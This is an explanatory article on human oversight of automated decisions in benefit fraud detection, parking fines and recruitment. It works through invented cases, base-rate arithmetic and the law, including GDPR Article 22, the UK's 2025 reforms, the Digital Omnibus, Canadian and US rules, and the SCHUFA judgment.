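# Human oversight of automated decisions in sanctions, investigations and whistleblower handling

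## What does it mean to have a human in an automated decision?

Human oversight of automated decisions is the practice of having people check, correct or stop software that makes or shapes decisions about other people. Welfare agencies use such software to pick out claims that may be fraudulent, employers to discipline workers, police forces to match faces, banks to compare customers' names with government lists, and companies to sort whistleblowers' reports. Some of this software learns patterns from past cases, and some applies fixed rules that a programmer wrote. Laws in many places require a human to take part, at least where the decision could seriously affect someone. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. The UK has its own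 version of the GDPR, which Parliament amended in 2025.

"Taking part" can mean very different things, and the differences are easiest to see in a single case.

### One claim, from intake to appeal

Joan is an invented claimant, but the rules in her case are those of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). She lives on Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes, which she would normally lose if her savings passed £16,000. Last year she received £20,000 in a type of compensation that DWP doesn't count as savings, so she is still entitled to her full benefit.

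When Joan first claimed, she asked for an advance to cover her bills, and a model gave her request a risk score, which estimates how likely a person is to have done something or to do it in future. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* is the official record of a real machine-learning classifier that assesses these requests before payment. The model's fairness assessment reports 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, so the appeal of automation is obvious. A high score can send a request to a member of staff, which is the first point where a person can become involved in the decision.

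The flag, a system's output marking a person or case for attention, comes later from her bank. Under a 2025 Act, DWP can send banks a notice requiring them to search for accounts that receive certain benefits and show signs of ineligibility, such as a balance above the savings limit. The bank's software finds Joan's account, and the bank sends DWP her name, her date of birth, her account details and the fact that she is over the limit. The law forbids the bank to share transactions, so it cannot tell DWP about the compensation payment, the one entry that would clear her. In its *Code of Practice on Eligibility Verification Notices*, published in May 2026, DWP undertakes not to treat such a flag as a sign of guilt and not to decide anyone's entitlement automatically on that information alone.

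Investigation begins when more software matches the account holder to a claimant. After that, DWP promises, staff "will always take the decision on any further enquiries or investigations". They must consider all the relevant information the department holds before they suspend a payment. If Joan reported her compensation, the matter may end there without her hearing of it. If she did not, a suspension could leave her without her income for weeks before anyone has found anything against her. *Benefits and banks*, Sullivan's August 2026 article for the charity Child Poverty Action Group, points out that the Act does not oblige DWP to make further enquiries, and that a claimant cannot appeal against a suspension.

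A finding is an official's conclusion about what happened. In Joan's case, it covers whether DWP overpaid her, by how much, and whether she misled it. Software can calculate the overpayment, but intent is harder to determine. Intent matters because *Benefit fraud*, the government's public guide, defines the offence as deliberately claiming something you are not entitled to. Investigators may therefore ask Joan to attend a formal interview, which can become part of a criminal case.

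Suppose the official wrongly concludes that Joan obtained £1,800 by fraud. Under its *Penalties policy*, DWP normally refers overpayments of £5,000 or more to prosecutors, who decide independently whether to prosecute. Below that, it can offer an administrative penalty of half the overpayment, with a minimum of £350. Joan would repay the £1,800, pay a £900 penalty and lose four weeks of benefit. She would not have to admit guilt, but DWP's investigators must be satisfied that there are grounds for a prosecution. If the official had attributed the overpayment to carelessness, the penalty would have been £50. A program could calculate any of these sums, but only after somebody has chosen between fraud and carelessness.

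Joan then normally has a month to ask DWP to reconsider, and after that she can appeal. Software might log her request and sort it into a queue. The people who matter at this stage are the official who reconsiders the decision and, if she appeals, the tribunal.

British officials would call what happened to Joan a sanction, and the government's guide lists the "sanctionable benefits" that a sanction can cut. The word also appears in "sanctions list", which is a government's or international body's register of people and organisations with whom it restricts dealings. Banks screen their customers against such lists. On the same day, Joan's bank could run one check on her account that might lead to a penalty (a fine, debt, suspension, dismissal or loss of benefit) and another that only establishes whether she is on a sanctions list.

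### Why a flag is not a finding

Suppose an agency runs a detection system on 100,000 claimants, 1% of whom are committing fraud. The system flags 90% of the fraudulent claimants and 5% of the honest ones.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,850 flags, 900 (about 15%) are correct. The rest are false positives, flags on people who have done nothing wrong. An official who opens a flagged file should therefore expect, before reading it, that the person is probably innocent.

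The system flags 5% of honest claimants, but 85% of the claimants it flags are honest. These two figures are easy to confuse, which makes it easy to miss how many flagged claimants are honest. Overall accuracy doesn't show this either. The system correctly classifies 94,950 out of 100,000 people, so a supplier could truthfully advertise it as 95% accurate, even though a system that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate.

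The trouble comes from the rarity of fraud. In general, the share of flags that are right is

(fraud rate × catch rate) ÷ (fraud rate × catch rate + honest rate × wrong-flag rate),

which here is 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.0495), or 0.154. If 10% of claimants were cheating, the same system would flag 9,000 guilty people and 4,500 innocent ones, and two flags in three would be right. With fraud at 1%, a better system that wrongly flagged only 1% of honest people would still accuse 990 of them alongside the 900 guilty. A human reviewer who cleared four out of five of the innocent, and never let a guilty person go, would bring the original system to exactly the same point. That would be good work, and more than half of the remaining suspects would still be innocent. A reviewer who sees only flags also has no chance of finding the 100 fraudsters the system missed.

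### Gates and switches

A human in the loop must act before any decision takes effect. A human on the loop watches a system that acts by itself, and can step in. Writers use both phrases loosely, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes defining them by the person's causal role. In effect, the test is what happens if the person does nothing. Her role is constitutive if no decision results, and corrective if the decision goes ahead anyway.

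Software could stop Joan's benefit in two ways. It could draft a letter that goes out only if an official approves it, or it could send the letter on Friday unless an official cancels it. The official may spend the same thirty seconds looking at the same screen in either case. But if the official is off sick on Friday, Joan keeps her money under the first arrangement and loses it under the second. A well-known scale of automation from 2000 lists these arrangements as levels five and six. Baum and Laux argue that the step between them is a change of kind, which the scale treats as one more increment.

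On this account, a compulsory sign-off is a gate even if the official never reads what she signs. Being in the loop depends on how an agency has set up its process, and it doesn't guarantee that anyone pays careful attention. It also depends on the decision, so "there is a human in the loop" is close to meaningless unless the speaker specifies which one. DWP's staff are in the loop when the department changes Joan's entitlement, but the bank's search could run from start to finish without anyone looking at her.

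Corrective roles differ in timing. An official who can cancel Joan's letter before it takes effect has what Baum and Laux call a synchronous role, even if the letters sit overnight in a batch. An auditor who reads last month's letters and adjusts the settings has an asynchronous role. A manager who sets limits in advance, such as no automatic stop for anyone with compensation on record, and revises them as results come in has an anticipatory role. Only the official can save Joan's payment this month, while the auditor and the manager protect later claimants.

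Human oversight generally means people checking, correcting or stopping an automated system. Baum and Laux use the term more strictly, for a corrective role whose holder is prepared and positioned to reduce the system's risks substantially. An official who clicks "approve" without thinking is in the loop but isn't overseeing the system in their sense. They conclude that a well-run switch may protect people better than a perfunctory gate. That is surely right, but it compares a good switch with a bad gate. An attentive gate might well do more for Joan than either, though it would take much more staff time. They also see a problem with having the same person help run a process and oversee it, since that person loses some of the distance needed to criticise it. Where an agency cannot avoid this, they suggest a separate, more senior overseer who looks at patterns across cases.

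The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), distinguishes human involvement from human intervention (*What are the ADM safeguards?*, 2026). Involvement means that a person takes part in making the decision, while intervention means that a person reviews an automated decision afterwards, when someone affected asks for it. A decision is solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling*. What counts as meaningful is a separate legal question. The guidance is a draft. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May, and in mid-November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

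If an official took a meaningful part in stopping Joan's benefit, the decision was not solely automated, so she has no data protection right to human intervention. Joan might find this odd, but she has to rely on DWP's own reconsideration process instead. Human intervention is also hard to classify as a gate or a switch. The reviewer is not a gate, because she arrives after the decision, and she is not simply a switch, because she can change Joan's own result and not just the system's future behaviour. Perhaps it is simplest to treat the review as a second decision, with the reviewer as its gate.

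A person in any of these positions may still show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence should have led to a different decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reasons in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that if an operator accepts an output mainly because a system produced it, the decision is in effect automated, whoever signed it. Some researchers call this "quasi-automation".

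Human-centred design means designing a system around the needs, limits and tasks of the people who use it and those it affects. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) traces it to fields such as human factors engineering, which study large systems where people and machines pass work back and forth. Its example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where staff uncovered the reactor core by mistake. Their instruments showed an open valve as closed, and none showed whether water covered the core. An official has a similar problem if the screen shows Joan's balance but not her compensation.

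### Why require a person at all?

Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers who call for a human in the loop rarely say what the human is for. They list nine possible roles, including slowing a process down and preserving jobs. Four reasons for involving a human apply most directly to penalties and investigations.

The plainest reason to involve a human is that machines make mistakes. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system that accused people of fraud and began to seize their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. A later audit, cited by Crootof and colleagues, found that 93% of its accusations were wrong, compared with 44% where a human reviewer had taken part. The cases that reached a reviewer may have differed from the others, so the gap does not reliably measure how much reviewers help, and a 44% error rate is still dreadful. If the only aim is to catch errors,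 an agency does not need a person in every decision. It could test samples and repair or withdraw the software. The EDPS warns against treating human review as a safety net that excuses a defective system.

A decision can also follow the rule correctly and still be wrong for the person. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) identifies this as one of the two worries behind oversight policies, alongside unreliability. It argues that rigid rules cannot respond to individual circumstances. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, goes further, arguing that only human judgment can serve individual justice, the idea that each case deserves assessment on its own merits. The argument is strongest for circumstances that nobody thought to write a rule about. DWP already has a rule for compensation payments like Joan's, and software with the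 right data could apply it, so hers is not the best example. Judging a case on its merits requires someone with time, discretion and a chance to hear from the claimant, ideally before her money stops. Binns acknowledges that individual judgment has to be reconciled with consistency, and that agencies may apply it unevenly, giving only some claimants a careful hearing.

Respect for the person is a different kind of reason, because its strong form doesn't depend on accuracy. On that view, letting a machine decide something important about Joan treats her as an object, so a human should decide even if the machine would do it better. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky, whom Crootof and colleagues cite, calls this view "neo-Luddite". The weaker form requires only that Joan can put her side and get reasons she can contest, and a good review after the decision might be enough. Legislators have not settled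 how much to promise. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, observes that no jurisdiction has precisely defined such a right.

Finally, someone should answer for the decision. Crootof and colleagues think it fair to hold the human in the loop responsible if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Without those, she becomes what the researcher M.C. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame and shields the system and the people who built or bought it. A junior official with hundreds of flags to clear in a morning is poorly placed to answer for Joan's penalty. The manager who chose the threshold may be the better candidate, even if she never opens a file.

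An agency that serves one of these purposes well can neglect another. A monthly audit of random cases might find more errors than individual reviews, but it would not give Joan a hearing. The ICO does not accept spot checks as human intervention, because the person affected does not initiate them. A caseworker with wide discretion would hear Joan out, but might decide her case differently from that of a neighbour with the same savings and explanation.

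## When may a machine decide alone?

Article 22 of the GDPR sets the rule for most organisations in the European Union. It gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions that software makes without a human. Regulators and most legal scholars read this as a prohibition that protects everyone automatically, as Lazcoz and de Hert explain in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems* (2022). The EU's Court of Justice took the same view in 2023, although the wording suggests that the protection applies only when somebody objects. An agency must therefore fit one of three exceptions before it automates its penalties.

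### A fine and a flag under Article 22

Article 22's prohibition applies only to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have a legal effect on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way.

Marek is an invented driver in an EU city. The city's camera cars read the number plates of parked vehicles, and its software checks each plate against a list of permits and posts a €60 fine to anyone without a permit. A separate program looks for permits that people may have obtained dishonestly and flags them for an inspector. In the same week, Marek receives a fine and the second program flags his permit without his knowledge.

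Article 22 clearly covers Marek's fine. The software decided that he must pay, and nobody looked at his file first. Owing the city money is a legal effect, and Article 22 sets no minimum amount, so €60 is enough. If a clerk had approved the fine, the city could argue that the decision was not solely automated, but that would depend on whether the clerk's involvement was meaningful.

The flag is a harder case because it is doubtful whether anyone has made a decision yet. Marek still has his permit, and the inspector may close the file after two minutes. If she investigates and then withdraws the permit, the decision is hers. On the ordinary reading, a flag that only opens an investigation falls outside Article 22.

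The rule on automated decisions could still apply if the city's system acted on Marek's permit automatically. If it froze the permit as soon as the flag appeared, the freeze would be a decision, even if an inspector later lifted it. A flag could also count as a decision if the inspector relied on it heavily enough. The 2023 judgment concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sold scores to lenders. The court held that producing a score was itself an automated decision where the lender drew strongly on it to accept or refuse a customer. A city whose inspectors cancel almost every flagged permit might face the same argument.

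Being under suspicion may also be a significant effect in itself. The Hague District Court considered a similar question in 2020, in a case about SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined official data to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Lazcoz and de Hert report that the court thought a risk report, and its entry in a register, had a significant effect on a person's private life. The court declined to say whether this met the GDPR's definition of an automated decision, because it could judge the SyRI legislation under the European Convention on Human Rights instead. Marek therefore has a reasonable argument about his flag, but I wouldn't call it a strong one.

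### What the exceptions allow

Article 22 lets software decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The city has no contract with Marek, although a private car park might claim to have one. He has not consented to automatic fines either, so the city needs a law that authorises them. The GDPR's preamble mentions that such a law could allow automated decisions for monitoring fraud and tax evasion.

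An organisation that relies on contract or consent must offer at least human intervention, a chance for the person to give their point of view, and a way to contest the decision. In 2021 the Italian data protection authority fined Foodinho, a food delivery platform, €2.6 million, partly because it relied on the contract exception without proper safeguards for its riders.

For decisions authorised by law, Article 22 requires only "suitable measures" and doesn't list any. The gap is odd because a state that automates penalties will almost always use this exception. The preamble suggests that human intervention should be available in every case, but it guides interpretation and is not binding. Lazcoz and de Hert note that national legislatures differ on both the safeguards and how much automation they permit. Marek's right to have a person look at his parking fine may therefore depend on which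 country he parked in.

A stricter rule applies to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. If Marek has a disabled person's permit and the software uses that fact to decide whether to fine him, a general law on parking enforcement may not be enough. The city would need his explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, along with suitable safeguards.

### Police and prosecutors

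If the police fine Marek for speeding, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 normally applies instead of the GDPR. The directive covers police, prosecutors and other authorities when they handle personal data to investigate crime or carry out criminal penalties. It takes effect through national legislation, and Article 11 sets out what that legislation must contain.

Article 11 requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises the decision. There is no exception for contract or consent, which makes sense because a suspect can't bargain with the police on equal terms. The authorising law must provide at least a right to human intervention. This gives Marek a firmer guarantee of human intervention against the police than the GDPR gives him against the city. But Article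 11 does not expressly add the rights to put his view and contest the decision.

The directive also restricts decisions that use sensitive data and bans profiling that discriminates against people on the basis of such data. Neither rule has much effect in the more common situation where software gives someone a high risk score and a detective decides to visit. The detective's decision usually takes the case outside the rule on solely automated decisions.

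### Britain turns the rule round

The UK kept the EU's version of Article 22 after Brexit. On 5 February 2026 it replaced that version with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. An organisation may now let software make a significant decision without meeting one of the three exceptions. It still needs a lawful basis for using the data, and the ICO's draft guidance includes "legitimate interests" among the bases to consider, which lets an organisation rely on its own interests if the person's interests do not outweigh them.

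In return, the organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards apply even where legislation authorises the decision. So the UK has made it easier to automate decisions, but it gives someone who receives an automatic government penalty clearer minimum protection than the EU does.

The law still prohibits software from making a significant decision alone using sensitive data unless the organisation meets extra conditions, such as explicit consent. It also prohibits software from making any significant decision alone where the organisation relies on "recognised legitimate interests", a new category that includes detecting crime and exempts the organisation from the usual balancing exercise. A shop that used this category to ban a suspected thief would need to involve a person in the decision.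 It might avoid that by relying on ordinary legitimate interests, but it would then have to weigh the suspect's interests against its own.

The reform probably matters more to companies than to DWP. Since 1998, legislation has allowed a computer to make social security decisions on the minister's behalf, so DWP could already claim legal authority for automated decisions. Joan's main protection from an automatic finding of fraud is DWP's own promise that staff will decide.

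For police and other law enforcement bodies, the equivalent rules are sections 50A to 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, which took full effect on the same day. They cover only adverse decisions. An automated decision that uses sensitive data is allowed only if the person has explicitly consented or the law requires or authorises the decision. The four safeguards are the same as those in the UK GDPR, but an authority can withhold them for certain reasons, such as to avoid obstructing an investigation or to protect national security. If it does, it must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

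If telling a suspect about a decision would give the investigation away, it is sensible to replace a review she can take part in with one she may never hear about. But the official who reconsiders the decision will then have the authority's file and nothing from her.

Ministers can also make regulations on whether human involvement counts as meaningful in particular kinds of case, if both Houses of Parliament approve. They could use this power to rule out rubber-stamping, or to declare that a fairly limited review is enough.

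### The EU's unfinished amendment

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The proposal would replace the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are allowed only under the three existing exceptions. This would forbid the same decisions as before, but it would remove the language of an individual right, and a court might one day attach some importance to that.

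The change to the contract exception would have had more practical effect. At present, a company must show that automation is "necessary" for the contract, and a critic can object that a human could have made the decision instead. The Commission's text would have removed that objection by applying the exception "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise". Under the explanatory text, a company choosing between equally effective automated systems should still pick the least intrusive, but it would not have to compare them with a human. The change would matter to an insurance customer or a delivery rider, but it would not alter Marek's fine, which depends on the exception for decisions authorised by law.

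National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, have gone back and forth on the idea:

- In February 2026 the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) dropped the amendment. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* welcomed this. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, thought the Commission's version could have made automated decisions easier to justify in contracts.
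- By 21 May the amendment was back. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) kept the wording about a right, but its explanatory text again allowed a company to automate a contractual decision that a human could make. A further draft from the Council of the EU (2026) contained the same point in June.
- Later in June the proposal came off the agenda of a meeting of national ambassadors because too few governments supported it, as Tar reported in *EU 'Digital Omnibus' talks delayed after latest draft lacks member-state support* (2026).
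- On 21 October the governments agreed a negotiating position. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, describes what it does about personal data, AI training and cookies, but does not mention Article 22. It would be unwise to assume that the June wording survived.

The European Parliament also has to agree. In June, a joint draft report from two of its committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier committee draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). But Parliament still had no position on 25 October, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026), and negotiations with the Council can't begin without one. On 19 November, a coalition of civil society groups, trade unions and others appealed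 to lawmakers in LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026) not to weaken people's rights.

The existing Article 22 remains in force for now. If the amendment passes, the police rules may change too, since according to the May draft, the EU was expected to adapt the Law Enforcement Directive afterwards.

### Canada, the United States and France

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, bases the human's role on how serious a decision's effects are. A federal department fills in a questionnaire about its system, and the score places the system at one of four impact levels. Software may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, where the effects are modest and usually reversible, but a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV, where the effects are serious and hard or impossible to reverse.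 A system that issued €60 parking fines would probably be rated near the bottom of this scale, while one that could cut off somebody's only income should be rated much higher.

The directive also covers software that only helps an official decide, so a department cannot avoid it by having someone sign off on the output. Its weak point is that departments score their own systems. Strong mitigation measures lower a system's score by 15%, which can move it from just inside Level III to Level II, where the department could remove the human from the final decision. That may be a reasonable trade-off, but the person affected has no say in it.

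The US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 to federal agencies in April 2025. The memorandum treats AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. AI can qualify whether or not a human oversees the decision. A system that flags possible fraud might qualify if officials relied on its flag as a main reason to stop someone's benefits, but probably not if the flag only prompted a phone call.

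The memorandum doesn't prohibit automated decisions. Agencies must test high-impact systems before use, assess and monitor them, train the people who operate them, and provide suitable human oversight and a route to human review or appeal where appropriate. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, for example because it would unacceptably impede critical operations. These requirements protect a person facing a penalty much less securely than a statute would.

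The French Constitutional Council, which reviews whether legislation is constitutional, considered a bill in June 2018 that gave public bodies more freedom to base individual decisions solely on an algorithm (decision 2018-765 DC). Senators objected that self-learning algorithms would leave officials applying rules they did not know in advance. The Council upheld the provision because it required public bodies to tell people that an algorithm made the decision, and barred them from using sensitive data or leaving an administrative appeal to the algorithm alone.

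The Council added that officials must have enough command of the system to explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled their case. A public body therefore cannot rely solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without official control and validation. This does not obviously rule out all machine learning. A city could train and test a model, then approve a version that stays unchanged until the next approval. The city would still have to explain each result, which is easy for a missing parking permit but may be very hard for a risk score built from hundreds of variables.

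### Is a general prohibition worth having?

The best argument for a prohibition is that most people won't use their safeguards. Suppose software issues 10,000 fines, 500 of them wrong, and one in five of the wrongly fined drivers objects. Human intervention can then correct at most 100 mistakes, however good the reviewer is. An official who checked every fine before it was issued and caught only half of the errors would stop 250, but she would have to read 10,000 files.

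Under a prohibition with exceptions, somebody must also justify automation publicly. If a city wants software to impose penalties alone, it must get a legislature to authorise this, and opponents can ask about errors and appeals before any penalty is issued. Under the UK's approach, an organisation can often make that choice internally. Safeguards that apply only after a decision also don't satisfy people who think that being judged by a machine is wrong in itself.

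Critics can reply that Article 22 bans some decisions that nobody minds. Its wording is not limited to adverse effects, so it can cover software that instantly approves a benefit claim. Requiring an official to approve the claim first might only delay the money. Marek's fine is similar because it depends on whether he had a permit. If the list of permits is accurate, a human adds little until Marek has something to say about the circumstances. A prompt and genuine review at that point may serve him better than a hurried one before the fine is issued.

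The word "solely" causes a more serious problem. As in Joan's case, meaningful human involvement also removes the safeguards, so an organisation may be tempted to add the cheapest involvement that will qualify, and the person affected can't easily tell whether it was meaningful. Lazcoz and de Hert point out that nobody has a right to know about the human whose involvement took the decision outside Article 22. They also record that the article's predecessor, in a 1995 directive, was poorly understood, rarely enforced and easy to get around.

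I think the prohibition on solely automated decisions is still worth keeping for serious penalties. Involving a person in the decision is a small burden compared with the harm of wrongly taking away someone's income, and the exception for decisions authorised by law still allows automated parking fines. But that exception needs a fixed minimum of safeguards, as the UK now has. The prohibition does little about flags, because an investigation nearly always involves a human.

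Lazcoz and de Hert would put more weight on the organisation's duty to show that its human reviewers make a difference to decisions. They suggest that the organisation examine the risks of its processing in a data protection impact assessment before the processing begins, and keep the assessment under review while the system runs. The GDPR requires such an assessment for extensive automated profiling that feeds into legally significant decisions. This requirement omits the word "solely", so the city might have to assess the program that flagged Marek even though an inspector makes the final decision on his permit.

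## When does a human reviewer's part count as real?

The GDPR does not specify how much an inspector must do for her part in withdrawing Marek's permit to count as meaningful. Europe's data protection authorities tried to clarify this in guidelines known as WP251, last revised in February 2018. Other regulators have since written their own tests.

### Four tests compared

Under WP251, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If its staff routinely apply the system's output without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection regulator (AEPD), quotes this passage and expands it into a checklist. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), part of the UK regulator's (ICO) unfinished draft guidance, lists five criteria. The ICO plans to draw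 on that guidance for a statutory code of practice.

California's rules cover technology that businesses use to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making in significant decisions. The rules don't apply to a business if its process has "human involvement". The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the three-part definition of that term. The state's Office of Administrative Law has given the rules final approval, according to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*.

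| | WP251 (2018) | AEPD | ICO draft (2026) | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | The organisation records the stage at which a person takes part | Before the decision applies to the person | Before the decision applies, while it can still change | No separate rule |
| Authority | Can change the decision | Can change it, free from pressure not to | Has discretion and authority to change it | Can make or change it |
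| Competence | Able to change the decision competently | Trained in the subject and the system | Understands the system's logic, limits and risks | Knows how to interpret and use the output |
| Information | All relevant data | Includes relevant facts that the system left out | The data and factors behind the decision | The output and any other relevant information |
| Consideration | Actual influence on the result | Diligence, and enough time for each case | Active review of every case | Reviews and analyses the information |

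The differences over what information a reviewer should consider could decide a case like Joan's. An official who rereads her bank balance meets the ICO's criterion of taking into account the data behind the flag, but still knows nothing about her compensation. The Spanish and Californian tests would push the official to look further. The ICO calls its list non-exhaustive, so it may expect more than the list includes, but its own example of an adequate review is undemanding. In that example, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and an HR manager reviews the data before issuing a warning, with no requirement to ask the employee why he was late.

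California requires the least competence of reviewers. A reviewer there might know that a red flag means "high risk" without knowing that most red flags are wrong. The ICO's draft would require reviewers to understand the system's limitations, which should include its false positive rate. The AEPD also expects subject knowledge, so only a health professional in the right specialty could properly review an automated diagnosis.

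Formal authority may not be enough either. The AEPD warns that an organisation may discourage staff from questioning a system it has paid for, limit how many results they can dispute, or cause problems for reviewers who dispute them. The ICO's five criteria do not mention this kind of pressure, but a reviewer who expects trouble for every disagreement has little discretion.

The ICO and the AEPD agree that a human reviewer must act before the decision takes effect. The AEPD points out that some effects arrive too quickly for this, as when a system stops somebody from boarding a flight. The ICO does not count designing the software as human involvement, because it happens long before anyone decides a particular case. Yet the ICO's draft treats a person as the decision-maker when software only applies a simple rule that the person set, such as a list of payment cards that a shop accepts. A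 British council that fined drivers by checking number plates against a permit list could use this passage to argue that the person who wrote the rule made the decision, so the safeguards for automated decisions never applied. The ICO probably does not intend that, since it lists fines among the decisions with legal effects, but it should clarify this in the final version.

Actual consideration is the hardest element to prove. The AEPD gives the example of a reviewer who must check 100 reports of 100 pages each every day, or about 21 pages a minute. That workload alone shows that she isn't reading them. The ICO requires human involvement in every case, because occasional spot checks leave some decisions unchecked, and it tells organisations to record what the human did.

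A record of clicks would not show that a reviewer's part was real. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, advise anyone who meets the phrase "human in the loop" to ask what effect the human has and whether any work shows it. WP251 similarly refers to "actual influence on the result". This can't mean that a reviewer must disagree with the system, because an inspector who carefully checks a correct flag and confirms it has done her job. The sensible reading is that she would have decided differently if the file had shown something different, and an organisation can test that only across many cases.

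### What the ICO found among employers

Between March 2025 and January 2026 the ICO examined how more than 30 employers used automated recruitment tools, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. The employers took part voluntarily. Most believed their software only supported decisions, because hiring managers had to look at candidates' scores, usually on a dashboard, and choose by hand who went through to the next stage.

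The ICO disagreed, concluding in *Meaningful human involvement* that employers were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions. It often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of weaker candidates. In one case study, the software rates each candidate red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but she concentrates on the greens, reviews some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO considers the red rejections solely automated, even though she made each one herself.

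So a single process can produce both human and automated decisions. A person decided to accept the successful candidate, but no one reviewed the rejected candidate properly, who has more reason to want safeguards. The ICO lets employers choose between reviewing every candidate properly and accepting that the decisions are automated, with the duties that follow.

The study covers only recruitment, and the ICO does not report how many of the employers fell short. Still, employers who volunteer to show a regulator their hiring process are unlikely to be the most careless. Dutch judges had already examined whether similar claims of human review by the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola were true.

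These findings cast doubt on survey figures suggesting that solely automated decisions are uncommon. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), which assesses the draft's likely costs and benefits, cites a government survey in which only 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data reported automated decision-making. In separate research on organisations that had adopted AI, 84% said they checked its outputs and 67% reported significant checking. The ICO infers that solely automated decisions are uncommon because many systems keep a human involved, but the employers in its own study would also have said they kept a human involved.

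In fraud detection, investigators open the files of claimants with high fraud scores, so the people at risk of a penalty do have their files read, although the investigator may be looking for reasons to confirm the flag. Claimants with low scores lose nothing if nobody reads their files. In recruitment, by contrast, the people harmed are the low-scoring applicants, whose files the recruiter hardly reads.

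### When the score is itself the decision

SCHUFA, the German credit agency, relied on a division of labour in which it calculated the scores and lenders made the decisions. In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether this kept SCHUFA outside Article 22.

A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court calls OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. The data protection authority rejected her complaint in 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

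The Court of Justice held that it is. Article 22 has three conditions, and SCHUFA's score met them all:

- There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the court read it broadly enough to include the calculation of somebody's creditworthiness.
- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the question put to the court described it as automated.
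- The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low, so the score affected the applicant significantly.

The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of its score, because it would have made no automated decision. The bank generally could not explain the score either, because it did not have the information. Two companies could then have avoided the rule by splitting the work between them.

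The court relied on how often a low score led to a refusal, and it did not examine whether the bank's employee could have approved the loan. The regulators' tests, by contrast, concentrate on the employee's training, authority and time.

SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless one of Article 22's exceptions applied. The court left the Wiesbaden judges to decide whether a provision of German data protection law authorised it, which they seriously doubted.

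The judgment also helps Marek with his parking fine. The court read Article 22 with the preamble and held that a law authorising automated decisions must give people at least human intervention, a chance to state their view and a way to challenge the result. A law that let the city fine him automatically without offering human review would probably fail to meet this requirement in any member state.

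### A fraud score on an investigator's desk

Suppose a contractor calculates fraud scores for a benefits agency in an EU country and sends the agency the high ones. As in the earlier example, 5,850 people are flagged, 900 of whom have committed fraud. The contractor's score is automated, and after the SCHUFA ruling it can probably count as a decision. It is harder to identify what effect the score determines.

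If investigators open a file on every flag and penalise only the 900, the score determines whom they investigate but has far less influence over whom they punish. If the agency suspends payments as soon as a flag arrives, the score determines the suspension, and losing an income is plainly a significant effect. This case is the closest parallel to the refused loan. If investigators find fraud in 5,500 of the 5,850 flagged cases, their findings almost always match the software's flags, and it would be hard to describe the score as mere preparation.

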